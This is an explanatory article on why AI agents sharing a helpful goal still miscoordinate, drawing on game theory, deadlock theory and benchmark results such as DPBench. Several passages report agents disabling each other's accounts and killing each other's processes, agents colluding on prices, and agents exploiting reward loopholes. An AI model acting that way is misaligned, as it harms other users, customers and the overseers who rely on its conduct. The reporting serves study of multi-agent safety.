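# Coordination failures among AI agents that share a helpful goal

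## Agents that share a goal but decide separately

Miscoordination is a bad joint result among agents whose goals do not conflict. AI agents that share a helpful goal can still get in each other's way, because each decides for itself what to do next, and a choice that is sensible on its own can fit badly with the others' choices. Computer scientists have worked on this problem in networks of computers for decades. It became more important in practice in 2025 and 2026, when companies began to use dozens, hundreds and in one case about ten thousand AI agents to work on a single problem.

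In a hypothetical rescue, a flood has stranded three people, one on a roof, one on a bridge and one on a hillock. Three drones are available, each able to help one person at a time, and one drone is enough for each person. All three drones share the goal of getting help to everyone soon, but no drone commands the others, and no human operator decides which drone flies where. The drones can exchange radio messages, though a message may arrive late or not at all. In the simplest version, the drones are identical and leave the same pad at the same moment, with full batteries and the same map. In a more complicated version, they are already in the air, at different distances from the three people and with different amounts of charge.

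### Agents, teams and a shared goal

An agent is a program that takes actions over many steps toward a goal. The software that steers a drone is an agent, but most of the agents that researchers have studied since 2025 run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text, including computer code. A language model by itself only writes text. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model tools, stored knowledge and other resources. With a harness, the model can run a command, read the result and choose the next command.

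A team is two or more agents that someone has set to work on a shared goal and that decide separately. If one program steered all three drones, it would be a single agent with three bodies, not a team, and none of the drones' movements could be unexpected.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives three reasons to use a team of agents instead of one. Parts of the task may have to happen in different places at once, as in the flood. The whole problem may be too complex for one agent to solve. And if one agent breaks down, others can still succeed in its place. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason specific to language models. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a large project may be more than any single agent can take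 in.

How a team divides and checks its work can change its results a great deal, even when the model stays the same. Lattimer and colleagues tested one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 research-level mathematics problems. Agents that worked independently solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that worked in organised phases solved 78%. The difference between 57% and 78% is only about five problems and could be chance, but the difference between 35% and 78% is hard to attribute to chance.

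Hammond and colleagues define a shared goal strictly, as identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents share a goal if they can only win a prize together, but not if each wants a prize that only one can win. Let *a* be the list of every agent's actions and *u*(*a*) the value of the result. Agents with a shared goal all have the same *u*, so they would agree that some list of actions *b* is best, and the shortfall *u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*) measures their miscoordination. People seldom meet this standard. Two footballers on the same team both want to win, but each may also care who scores. Software agents can easily come close, since a developer can give them all the same instruction word for word.

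Calling such agents well-intentioned assumes that each one wants the good outcome, is honest about what it knows and plans, and gains nothing by beating the others. ("Wants" describes how an agent ranks results and picks its actions; it implies nothing about feelings.) Such agents can still compete to help, as when two drones race to the roof, but their interests don't conflict, and the drone that arrives second loses only time and battery.

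The assumption that agents are honest and share a helpful goal is deliberately generous. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by the company that makes the Claude models, notes that current agents still invent facts and exploit loopholes in how their work earns reward. But if a team fails even under this assumption, selfishness and deceit are not the cause, and making each agent kinder or more honest would not fix the failure.

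Agents that share a goal may also be symmetric, meaning that they have the same abilities, the same information and the same way of deciding. The drones on the pad are symmetric, unlike those already in the air. Perfect symmetry is rare among people, but software agents routinely come close to it. Anthropic points out that agents differ only in the text they see, the software around them and the model they run on, and that when these match, agents tend to act alike even when they have endless options. In one of the company's tests, 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same moment to build a computer game. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the code, under any name, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". Lattimer and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that when agents run on the same model or closely related ones, their errors tend to coincide, so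 a second opinion from a teammate is worth less than one from another person would be.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among several agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether cooperation is desirable and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when cooperation is desirable and the agents have the same goals, or nearly the same. Conflict occurs when cooperation is desirable but the goals only partly overlap. They use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for some agent without being worse for another. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but should not have, usually in secret and at someone else's expense. They don't count fully opposed goals as a source of failed cooperation, because one side's gain is always the other's loss and the two have nothing to cooperate about.

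In an experiment from the same report, Hammond and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, extra training as drivers. One learned the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Both meant to let the ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The experiment shows that two competent agents with the same goal can miscoordinate and block a road. It gives little evidence of how often such failures arise on their own, because the researchers trained the models to follow conflicting rules and the models had no chance to agree on a side beforehand.

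In its experiments, Anthropic gave agents incompatible goals instead of a shared one. The company put three instances of one Claude model to work on the same Python program and told each to translate it into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours they disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' processes. Better coordination could not have satisfied all three sets of instructions, although from outside the agents resembled a team whose members undo each other's work by accident.

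In another test, three to eight agents played sellers of the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The agents coordinated successfully, but in a real market customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

The line between miscoordination and conflict is not sharp. Two self-driving cars with different owners have slightly different interests, since each owner wants to arrive first. But Hammond and colleagues note that a collision would be so much worse than arriving second that the cars' goals are identical for practical purposes. The rescue drones are a clear case of miscoordination.

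### What a team has in common with a network of computers

Engineers met most of these difficulties in distributed systems long before language models existed. A distributed system is a set of separate computers that work together by sending each other messages, like the machines behind a large website. Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that a team of language-model agents has the same basic structure, and base the comparison on four properties.

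Each agent works from its own context, the text in front of it, and sees only part of what the team has done, just as each computer in a distributed system has its own memory and no view of the whole. Of the three drones, only the one above the bridge can see the person there.

The agents also act at the same time. This makes a team fast, but it also causes much of its trouble, because an agent may act on information that has just gone out of date or change something that a teammate is also changing. Agents have to send messages to find out what the others are doing, and messages take time and effort. If every agent may message every other, the number of possible channels grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Three drones have three channels, while ten thousand agents would have about fifty million.

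The last property is that any member can fail. A computer can crash or return corrupted data, and an agent can stall or state something false, which its teammates may then build on. When one drone stops responding, the other two cannot tell whether it has crashed, is busy with a rescue or has only lost radio contact.

Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Computers exchange messages in fixed formats with one exact meaning, while agents write to each other in ordinary language, which can be vague. Engineers usually assume that a machine fails in some well-defined way, such as stopping, but an agent may keep working and deliver something subtly wrong. Mieczkowski and colleagues think these mismatches make the comparison more useful, since each one shows where new theory is needed. That seems right for predicting what kinds of problems a team will have. The mismatches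 are a bigger problem for guarantees, because a proof that assumes exact messages and well-defined failures does not automatically hold for agents.

Agents that share a helpful goal but decide separately can fail in four main ways. They may come to a standstill because each is waiting for another. They may duplicate effort, with two or more doing a job that needed only one. They may obstruct each other, when one agent's helpful act blocks, overwrites or undoes another's. Or they may leave a task undone because each leaves it to the others, a pattern known from human groups as diffusion of responsibility.

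### Where such teams work in 2026

Most of the large agent teams with a public record work on software and mathematics, where the agents share files. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project. Cursor began with a self-coordinating team, in which agents of equal status chose their own tasks as they worked and claimed them through a shared file. Lin reports some form of all four failures in set-ups with too little structure, and Cursor switched to a system in which some agents plan tasks and others carry them out. That system wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week in an attempt to build a web browser from scratch. The report is an engineer's account of what the company tried in turn and has no controlled comparison, but it covers real work at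 a scale few experiments have reached.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger effort. In September 2026 the company published a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, all able to message others in the group, and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on this problem took 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's staff organised part of the work. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems when this one began to look promising, and had another AI tool collect each group's most useful ideas to pass on.

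Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source software projects to search for security flaws. The team found 266 flaws, compared with 21 found by agents that each searched an assigned section of code alone. This comparison overstates the team's advantage, because the team processed about four times as much text and could search code outside the lone agents' assigned sections. Within the sections that both searched, the two methods found flaws about as efficiently. Individual mistakes also matter less in this kind of task, since an agent that misses a flaw does not disrupt the others' searches.

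Anthropic sells a version of the same idea to programmers. Its manual, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes agents that message each other directly and pick tasks from a shared list. The feature is experimental and off by default. When the work involves edits to the same file or many interdependent steps, Anthropic instead recommends a single session, or helpers that report to one main agent.

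Researchers disagree about whether better models will make such caution unnecessary. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect miscoordination to fade as agents became better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Agents with the same preferences have no motive to lie, so one can announce its plan and the others can adapt to it. Problems should remain mainly where there is no time to communicate or communication takes too many resources. Eighteen months later Anthropic concluded that neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour by each agent is enough by itself to produce coordination. Some of its evidence concerns conflict between agents with incompatible instructions. But in its game-building tests the agents had a common project, a forum and twelve hours, and large teams of the older models still failed to combine most of what they had written.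 Newer models combined far more of their work, though several did so largely by avoiding one another's files.

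## Why good intentions do not settle who does what

Moral philosophers and game theorists studied this kind of team long before anyone could build one out of software. They found that every member of a group can do the best it can, given what the others do, and the group can still get a worse result than it could have had. The argument has four steps:

1. The best act for each helper depends on what the other helpers do.
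2. More than one joint plan can be stable, in the sense that no helper could improve the result by changing only its own part.
3. A helper who wants the best outcome does not thereby know which of these plans the others will follow.
4. Good will alone therefore does not guarantee the best result.

### Two buttons

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan illustrates the argument with two people called Whiff and Poof. Each has a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The outcome has a value of 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

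Regan uses the case to test act-utilitarianism, the doctrine that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. Whiff should push if Poof pushes, since 10 is more than 0, and should not push if Poof does not, since 6 is more than 0. The same holds for Poof. If neither pushes, each has done the best thing available given what the other did, so by this standard neither has acted wrongly. But the result is 4 units worse than it could have been.

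Game theorists call such a stable combination a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The buttons have two obvious equilibria, both pushing and neither pushing. When everyone shares the same goal, the best joint plan is always an equilibrium, because if one player could improve the result by changing its own choice, the plan would not have been the best. Reaching the best result therefore requires each member to make its best choice given what the others do, but that doesn't guarantee the best result.

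Regan thinks Whiff and Poof should both push, but denies that this follows from the instruction to do the most good you can in the circumstances. If Poof does not push, Whiff makes things worse by pushing. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had argued that two rational, well-informed people of good will would each act so that their combined action did the most good. In Regan's view, Mackie asserts that they would coordinate but never explains how the act-utilitarian principle would lead them to do so.

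The principle can still fail when each agent assigns probabilities to what the other will do. If Whiff treats Poof as equally likely to push or not, pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing 3, so Whiff pushes, and Poof does the same. In a variant, Regan changes only the value of Whiff pushing alone, from 0 to 5. Whiff still pushes, for an average of 7.5 against 3. But for Poof, pushing is now worth 5 on average and not pushing 5.5, so Poof doesn't push, and they get 5 when they could have had 10.

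Game theorists study an even simpler version called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "Hi" or "Lo" without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing Lo is an equilibrium, even though Hi looks like the only sensible choice. A player should choose Hi if the other is more than one-third likely to choose it, but the other player faces the same problem, so neither has a firm starting point for their reasoning. Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, calls it ironic that game theory, which is central to how people understand coordination, has no straightforward explanation for some of the simplest forms of coordination.

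In Hi-Lo, the players' interests already coincide, so making them kinder would change nothing. Kindness could help in the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although, as Gold and Sugden (2007) point out, both would be better off if both cooperated. A player who cared enough about the other's result would cooperate.

### Matching and splitting

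The buttons and Hi-Lo are matching games, in which the players want to make the same choice. Rescuers more often face a splitting game, in which they need to make different choices. Suppose two of the identical drones on the pad are available to help two stranded people, one on the roof and one on the bridge. The drones help both people if they split up, but only one if they fly to the same place. The two ways to split up are equally good, and nothing about the drones indicates which drone should go where.

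Suppose each drone flies to the roof with probability *p*, independently of the other. They split up with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so on average they help 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*) people. They do best when *p* is one half, as if each tossed a fair coin, and then they help 1.5 people on average. If three drones choose at random among three people, they help about 2.1 people on average and reach all three only two times in nine.

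*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with the same payoffs, in which two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers. If one taxi picks its group by tossing a coin, the expected payoff is 1.5 whatever the other does. Both taxis tossing coins is therefore an equilibrium, although they would get 2 if each reliably took a different group.

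They also prove a general theorem about symmetric games in which all players share one payoff. If all the players follow the same strategy, and they could not improve the result by all making the same small change, then no single player can improve it alone by a change of any size. This matters for AI because developers often train one set of parameters and give it to every agent. Such training can settle on the coin toss, and no agent could then do better on its own. To get the full 2, the taxis would have to change together and in different directions.

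Splitting up is not always worth attempting. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They earn 1 if all choose *a*, very slightly more if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chose *b* with probability one tenth and *c* otherwise, exactly one would choose *b* only about 39% of the time, so they do much better if they all choose *a*.

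Regan also describes a splitting game, in which the result is worth 4 if exactly one of two people pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If each person decides by flipping a fair coin, the average is 2.75, which is less than the 3 they get if both push. The best rule for both to follow is to push with probability four fifths, which gives an average of 3.2.

| Game | Both choose the first option | Both choose the second option | They choose differently | Best average if both follow the same rule |
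|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons (push, leave alone) | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Hi-Lo (Hi, Lo) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two drones (roof, bridge) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Splitting with buttons (push, leave alone) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |

Two agents with a shared rule can reach the best result in the matching games but not in the splitting games, even if both know the payoffs and follow the rule perfectly. A similar difficulty arises when a job needs one helper out of many, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

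### Reasoning as a team

Whiff and Poof might do better to ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other does?" The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed this idea into a theory of team reasoning. An agent that reasons as a team member works out which combination of actions is best for the team, then does its part. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that this can make it rational to choose the outcome that is best for everyone, provided that the agent identifies with the group. Two such agents would both push their buttons, and both would choose Hi. This condition may be easier to meet with software than with people, since a developer can build this way of reasoning into every agent.

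Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, is an early version of the same idea. Under it, each agent should be ready to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. It should identify those agents, find out how the non-cooperators will behave, work out the best plan for the cooperators given that behavior, and do its part.

It is hard for agents to identify who else will cooperate. If Whiff and Poof each mistake the other for someone who won't, neither pushes, and each sees the other behave as expected. Regan argues that to cooperate, each must understand the situation, believe that the other understands it and means well, and not be mistaken about what the other believes in turn. The theory guarantees the best joint result only for agents who complete every step correctly, including identifying the other cooperators. Agents that run on one model under one instruction start with a large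 advantage in this step, but they can lose it during the work, for instance when one drone stops responding.

Team reasoning is a convincing answer to Hi-Lo, but it also leaves open what to do when several plans are equally good. Regan changes the buttons so that the result is worth 10 if both push and also 10 if neither does. Even two perfect cooperators who know all about each other then seem to have only an even chance of matching. The drones have the same problem. The two ways of splitting up are equally good, so team reasoning does not decide which drone takes the roof.

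### When agents can predict each other

Identical agents can also predict each other by looking at themselves. If two copies of a program receive exactly the same input and make no random choices, they will do the same thing. In the button example, the only possible results are then 10 if both push and 6 if neither does, so a program that takes this into account will push.

Regan considers a similar argument for people, in which Whiff thinks, "If I push, Poof will push." Regan rejects it because it seems to require that each person's choice cause the other's. Copies of a program act alike because they run the same code, so neither copy's choice has to cause the other's. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should choose as if its copy's choice depended on its own, but the prediction that the copy will act the same way is sound, and in matching games it leads the agent to the right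 act.

Identical agents do worse in splitting games. Two exact copies that make no random choices always fly to the same place and help only one person, which is worse on average than if each tossed a coin. Predicting this doesn't help them, because if one drone reasons that its twin will take the roof and so heads for the bridge, the twin reasons the same way and heads for the bridge too. For the same reason, identical agents that make no random choices can't elect a leader.

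Language models usually do include some randomness, because the software picks each word partly by chance. But the odds are rarely even. For example, 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name. If each drone had a 90% chance of choosing the roof, they would help only 1.18 people on average, slightly more than exact copies would.

### Choices that stand out

People often coordinate without talking because one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling began the study of such options, now known as focal points. The philosopher Regan draws on Schelling's work for the example of two people who each write "heads" or "tails" and win if they write the same word. The payoffs favour neither word, but Regan expects most pairs to succeed, usually by writing "heads". Habit is only part of the explanation. People who know baseball and have to agree on Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio or Sandy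 Koufax should settle on Koufax, the only pitcher, even if they would have no reason to prefer him when choosing alone. These are predictions, not experimental results.

Sometimes the option that stands out is not the best one. In one of Regan's examples, two people choose among three options. They get 2 if they match on the first, 3 if they match on the second or the third, and nothing if they differ. They cannot tell the second and third apart, so if both aim for 3, they have an even chance of matching and get 1.5 on average. They should both choose the first option, because it is the only one of its kind.

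Copies of the same model probably find the same things salient, which helps when they need to make the same choice. When they need to split up, it can send them all to the same place. For example, if the roof stands out on the map, both drones go there. A useful cue for splitting has to give each agent a different job. The drones already in the air can use their distances and battery charge as cues, but the drones on the pad have none. Precedent can also help. Regan notes that if two people happen to choose differently the first time, they can repeat their choices the next time.

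When people face the same choice repeatedly, a regular pattern can even replace chance. Regan imagines a lawn that people have 1,000 opportunities a year to cross, where the best number of crossings is 100. If everyone stays off, they give up some harmless short cuts, and if everyone crosses, they ruin the grass. If people cross with probability one tenth at each opportunity, the total will probably be close to 100. But if the opportunities are split evenly among 100 people, each person can cross once a year, and the total is exactly 100. A hundred agents that share a computer with limited capacity could ration their use in the same way, as long as they know how many they are and don't all take their turn at once.

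### What agents can settle by talking

The obvious remedy, which Hammond and colleagues had in mind, is to let the agents communicate. One drone announces that it will go to the roof, so the other goes to the bridge. This should work much of the time.

Even after Whiff and Poof agree to push, what each should do still depends on what it expects the other to do. If Poof keeps the agreement, Whiff should keep it too, but if Poof breaks it, Whiff should also break it. Regan concludes that both keeping the agreement and both breaking it are stable, just as before. The agreement helps if each has reason to expect the other to keep it. Developers can largely supply that reason by building agents that keep their word, but it is harder to ensure that every message arrives.

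Halpern and Moses analyse the standard example, the coordinated attack problem, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). Two generals and their armies camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but if one army attacks alone, it loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

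General A sends a messenger to tell General B to attack at dawn, and the messenger arrives. A does not know this, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm it, and so on. Even if every message gets through, the generals never reach a point where both can safely attack.

To prove that no procedure can guarantee a joint attack, suppose one does, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages with which it can succeed. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the procedure guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The procedure could therefore succeed with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. The number cannot be zero either, because then B would never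 have heard of the plan.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and that messages which may get lost cannot create it. Even if the generals don't have to attack at the same moment, no procedure can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

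This rules out certainty, but Halpern and Moses note that, under suitable assumptions about delivery, a procedure can ensure that if one general attacks, the other very probably will too. Suppose A sends five messengers, each with an independent 90% chance of getting through, and then attacks at dawn without waiting for an answer. If B attacks when at least one messenger arrives, A has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking alone.

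Delayed messages cause less trouble than lost ones. If every message arrives but nobody knows exactly when, the agents still cannot all gain common knowledge at the same instant. But they can know that everyone will have the message within a short interval, and Halpern and Moses point out that this is enough for many purposes. In distributed databases, for example, different sites record the same transaction at slightly different times.

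How much the generals' problem matters to a team therefore depends on how much harm a half-finished joint action does. Two drones that must lift a stretcher together face this problem because the stretcher tips over if only one lifts. When drones are dividing up people to rescue, a lost message usually only wastes a flight, so a message that very probably arrives is good enough.

### The cost of working out a joint plan

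If agents can seldom talk, someone could write them a plan beforehand. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to find the best plan. In their model, the situation changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through the agents' actions. Each agent sees only its own observations, and all share one reward. A plan specifies what each agent should do after every sequence of observations it might make. One planner writes the plan for the whole team, so disagreement and misunderstanding don't add to the difficulty.

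Even small problems have a huge number of plans. Suppose that at each of five steps, an agent makes one of two possible observations and then picks one of two actions. It may face 62 sequences of observations, and a plan picks an action for each one, so there are 2⁶² possible plans, or about 4.6 billion billion. For two agents, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of plans.

For one agent that sees the whole situation, some methods avoid checking them all, and the time they need grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. For one agent with a partial view, known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This means that no polynomial method can solve every such problem, and that any exact method very probably takes doubly exponential time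 in the worst case, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. With three or more agents, this holds even if their combined observations would reveal the whole situation.

Their proof uses a puzzle that shows where the difficulty comes from. Two squares are picked at random from an enormous grid, and each agent is shown one of them. Each agent then names a type of tile for its square without knowing which square the other has seen. If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same, and if the squares are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. The agents can be sure of success only if they have agreed beforehand on a tiling for the entire grid, and working out whether one exists can be extremely hard.

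This is a worst-case result about finding the best plan for a limited number of steps. Many real problems have a simpler structure, and a team may do well with a plan that is good but not the best. If the agents could share everything they saw instantly and without using any resources, they could plan like a single agent. In practice, sharing takes time away from the task. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, two robots pushing a box may do better to communicate only occasionally, so that they can spend more time pushing.

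## When agents wait for each other

A deadlock is a standstill in which each agent waits for something that another holds or must do first. Suppose two drones are preparing to rescue two different people. Each rescue requires a winch and a stretcher, and their launch pad has only one of each. One drone picks up the winch, the other picks up the stretcher, and each waits for the tool it lacks. Neither takes off, even though they share the goal of saving both people and the pad has enough equipment for either rescue.

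### Four conditions for a deadlock

Designers of operating systems ran into this problem when computers began to run several programs at once. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks* (1971), a survey of the early work, list four conditions that must all hold:

- Mutual exclusion: only one agent can use a tool at a time. The drones cannot share the winch.
- Wait-for: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more. The drone with the winch does not put it down.
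- No preemption: nobody can take a tool from an agent that has not finished with it. Neither drone can pull the missing tool out of the other's grip.
- Circular wait: the agents form a closed chain, each holding something that the next one needs. The drone with the winch waits for the drone with the stretcher, which waits for the drone with the winch.

A "tool" can be anything that agents must use one at a time. For software agents, it is often a file or a database. It can also be a place. Coffman and colleagues describe four lines of cars around a square block, where the car at each corner needs the space that another line occupies.

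A team that rules out any one of the conditions cannot deadlock. Mutual exclusion usually has to stay, but Coffman and colleagues credit Havender, who had written about an IBM operating system, with a way to remove each of the others. To remove the wait-for condition, an agent asks for everything it needs at once and starts only when it has it all. This can leave a tool idle for a long time before the agent uses it. To remove the no-preemption condition, an agent that cannot get its next tool gives back the ones it has and asks again for the full set. This works if stopping halfway does little harm, but a drone cannot safely give up its winch while someone is on it. To prevent a circular wait, all agents take tools in the same fixed order. If every drone must take the winch before the stretcher, no drone holds the stretcher while it waits for the winch.

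A team can also let deadlocks happen and then break them. If there is only one of each tool, the team is deadlocked exactly when a chart of who holds what and who wants what contains a loop. If there are several identical winches, a loop may be harmless, because an agent outside it may soon return one. To break a deadlock, the system can make the stuck agents abandon their work one at a time until the rest can continue. Detecting deadlocks this way requires seeing the whole chart, but each agent usually sees only part of it.

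### Livelock, mutual deference and slowness

In a livelock, agents keep acting and reacting but the task makes no progress. Oracle's tutorials for the Java programming language give the example of two people who meet in a corridor. Each steps aside for the other, but both step towards the same wall, so they still block each other. Then both step towards the opposite wall and are blocked again. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two robots that each retreat to avoid a collision and can go on retreating indefinitely. One of Havender's remedies carries the same risk. If both drones put down their tools at the same moment and try again at the same moment, they can repeat this forever.

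Mutual deference, in which each agent gives way to the other, can produce either kind of failure. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called it "After you"-"After you" blocking. In an example from his *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, two programs each announce that they want to enter a protected stretch of code, notice the other's announcement, withdraw and try again, which is a livelock. In *Deadlock*, another of the Java lessons, two courteous friends follow a rule that whoever bows must stay bowed until the other has a chance to return the bow. If they bow at the same time, both stay down forever.

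Unlike a deadlocked team, a slow team will finish if left alone. A waiting agent often can't tell which kind of team it is in. For example, a drone without a stretcher sees the same thing whether its teammate is stuck or late. Engineers often set a time limit and treat any longer wait as a failure. Shortening the limit reduces the time wasted on teammates that will never finish, but it also risks interrupting teammates that were about to.

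### The dining philosophers

In Dijkstra's best-known example of deadlock, five philosophers sit at a round table and alternate between thinking and eating spaghetti. There is one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. The philosophers are numbered 0 to 4, and each one's left fork has the same number as the philosopher. The right fork has the next number up, except that philosopher 4's right fork is fork 0.

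An obvious rule is to pick up the left fork, then the right one, eat, and put both down. This works as long as the philosophers get hungry at different times. If all five get hungry at once, each takes the left fork, and no forks remain on the table. Each then waits for a fork that the neighbour on the right will put down only after eating.

Now suppose all five always pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first instead. Philosophers 0 to 3 still start on the left, but philosopher 4 starts on the right, with fork 0. If all reach out at once, philosophers 0 and 4 want the same fork, and only one of them can get it. If philosopher 0 gets it, fork 4 stays on the table. Philosopher 3 picks it up, eats and puts down both forks, which lets philosopher 2 eat, and so on.

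The rule works for any number of agents and any arrangement of tools. In a circular wait, every agent would hold one fork and wait for another with a higher number. The numbers would rise from each agent to the next, so the chain could never return to its starting point. Dijkstra accepted this proof but called the solution "so ugly" because the order of the forks is arbitrary.

One philosopher acting differently is also enough to prevent deadlock. Suppose four reach for the left fork first and one reaches for the right. The circle closes only if everyone holds a single fork on the same side, which cannot happen here because the odd one out never holds only a left fork and the others never hold only a right one. Any of the five could be the odd one out, but identical agents have no way to choose which, just as the drones on the pad cannot choose which of them takes the roof. Numbered forks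 avoid this difficulty because all five philosophers can follow the same rule, and the numbering results in one of them reaching for the opposite side first.

A lasting difference between agents can be unfair, however, if the same agent always has to wait. Chandy and Misra (1984), who generalised the philosophers' problem, therefore looked for methods that distinguish between agents but still treat them fairly.

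### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models can solve this problem themselves. At each step, a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held, or wait. It could see only its own state and whether the two forks beside it were free. Every philosopher had instructions to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. Each run lasted at most 30 steps and counted as a deadlock if every philosopher held exactly one fork or the group made no progress for a set number of steps.

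With five philosophers and no messages, the share of runs that ended in deadlock was as follows:

| Player | All act at once | Take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, four of the five models deadlocked clearly more often than players who moved at random. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 runs, too close to the random players' 4 of 30 to distinguish. Copies of a model often all reach the same way at the same moment, which random players seldom do. But random players ate less, producing about 0.30 meals per step, while GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok each managed about 0.45 despite their deadlocks.

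In a transcript from an earlier version of the paper, similar reasoning caused the problem. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each noticed that both forks were free, decided that a consistent order would help, and took the right fork. The classical solution also uses a consistent order, but it numbers the forks and has every agent take the lower-numbered one first. Having every agent start with the fork on its right doesn't prevent deadlock.

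Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most:

| Change for Gemini | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
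| Advice to pause sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Rule that odd and even seats start with different hands | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages made almost no difference, probably because each philosopher sent its message together with its move. By the time a neighbour read the plan, the sender had already acted on it. In the longer discussions, the philosophers could read each other's plans and revise their own before touching a fork. These discussions took four to five times as many calls to the model.

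The instructions worked just as well without any extra calls. The advice to pause relies on agents pausing at different times, much as some methods for electing a leader use random timeouts. The odd-even rule guarantees that some philosophers start on the left and others on the right, so they cannot all end up waiting for each other in a circle. The paper calls this "resource ordering", although the rule sets which side each philosopher starts on by seat and does not put the forks in order. Gemini followed it so exactly that all 20 runs produced the same number of meals, but the meals were shared less equally than under any other change in the table.

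Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the failure lies more in the protocol around the model than in the model's ability. The Gemini results support this, since the same model went from 27 deadlocks in 30 runs to none in 20 after one paragraph was added to its instructions. Still, somebody had to supply that paragraph, because the agents did not work out a safe rule from the default instructions, which already explained deadlock and told them to avoid it.

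Claude and Grok failed differently, stalling even when they took turns. Claude waited in about 36% of its actions in this condition, compared with 11% for Gemini. In the Claude runs that reached the time limit, philosophers alternated between waiting and trying and failing to take a fork, and nobody ever held two forks or put one down. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these runs as deadlocks but note that they were not circular waits. Unless every philosopher holds a fork, at least one fork is free and the group can still make progress, so these stalls look more like mutual deference. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that telling the models to wait less would probably help, but they did not test this.

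### How far the DPBench results reach

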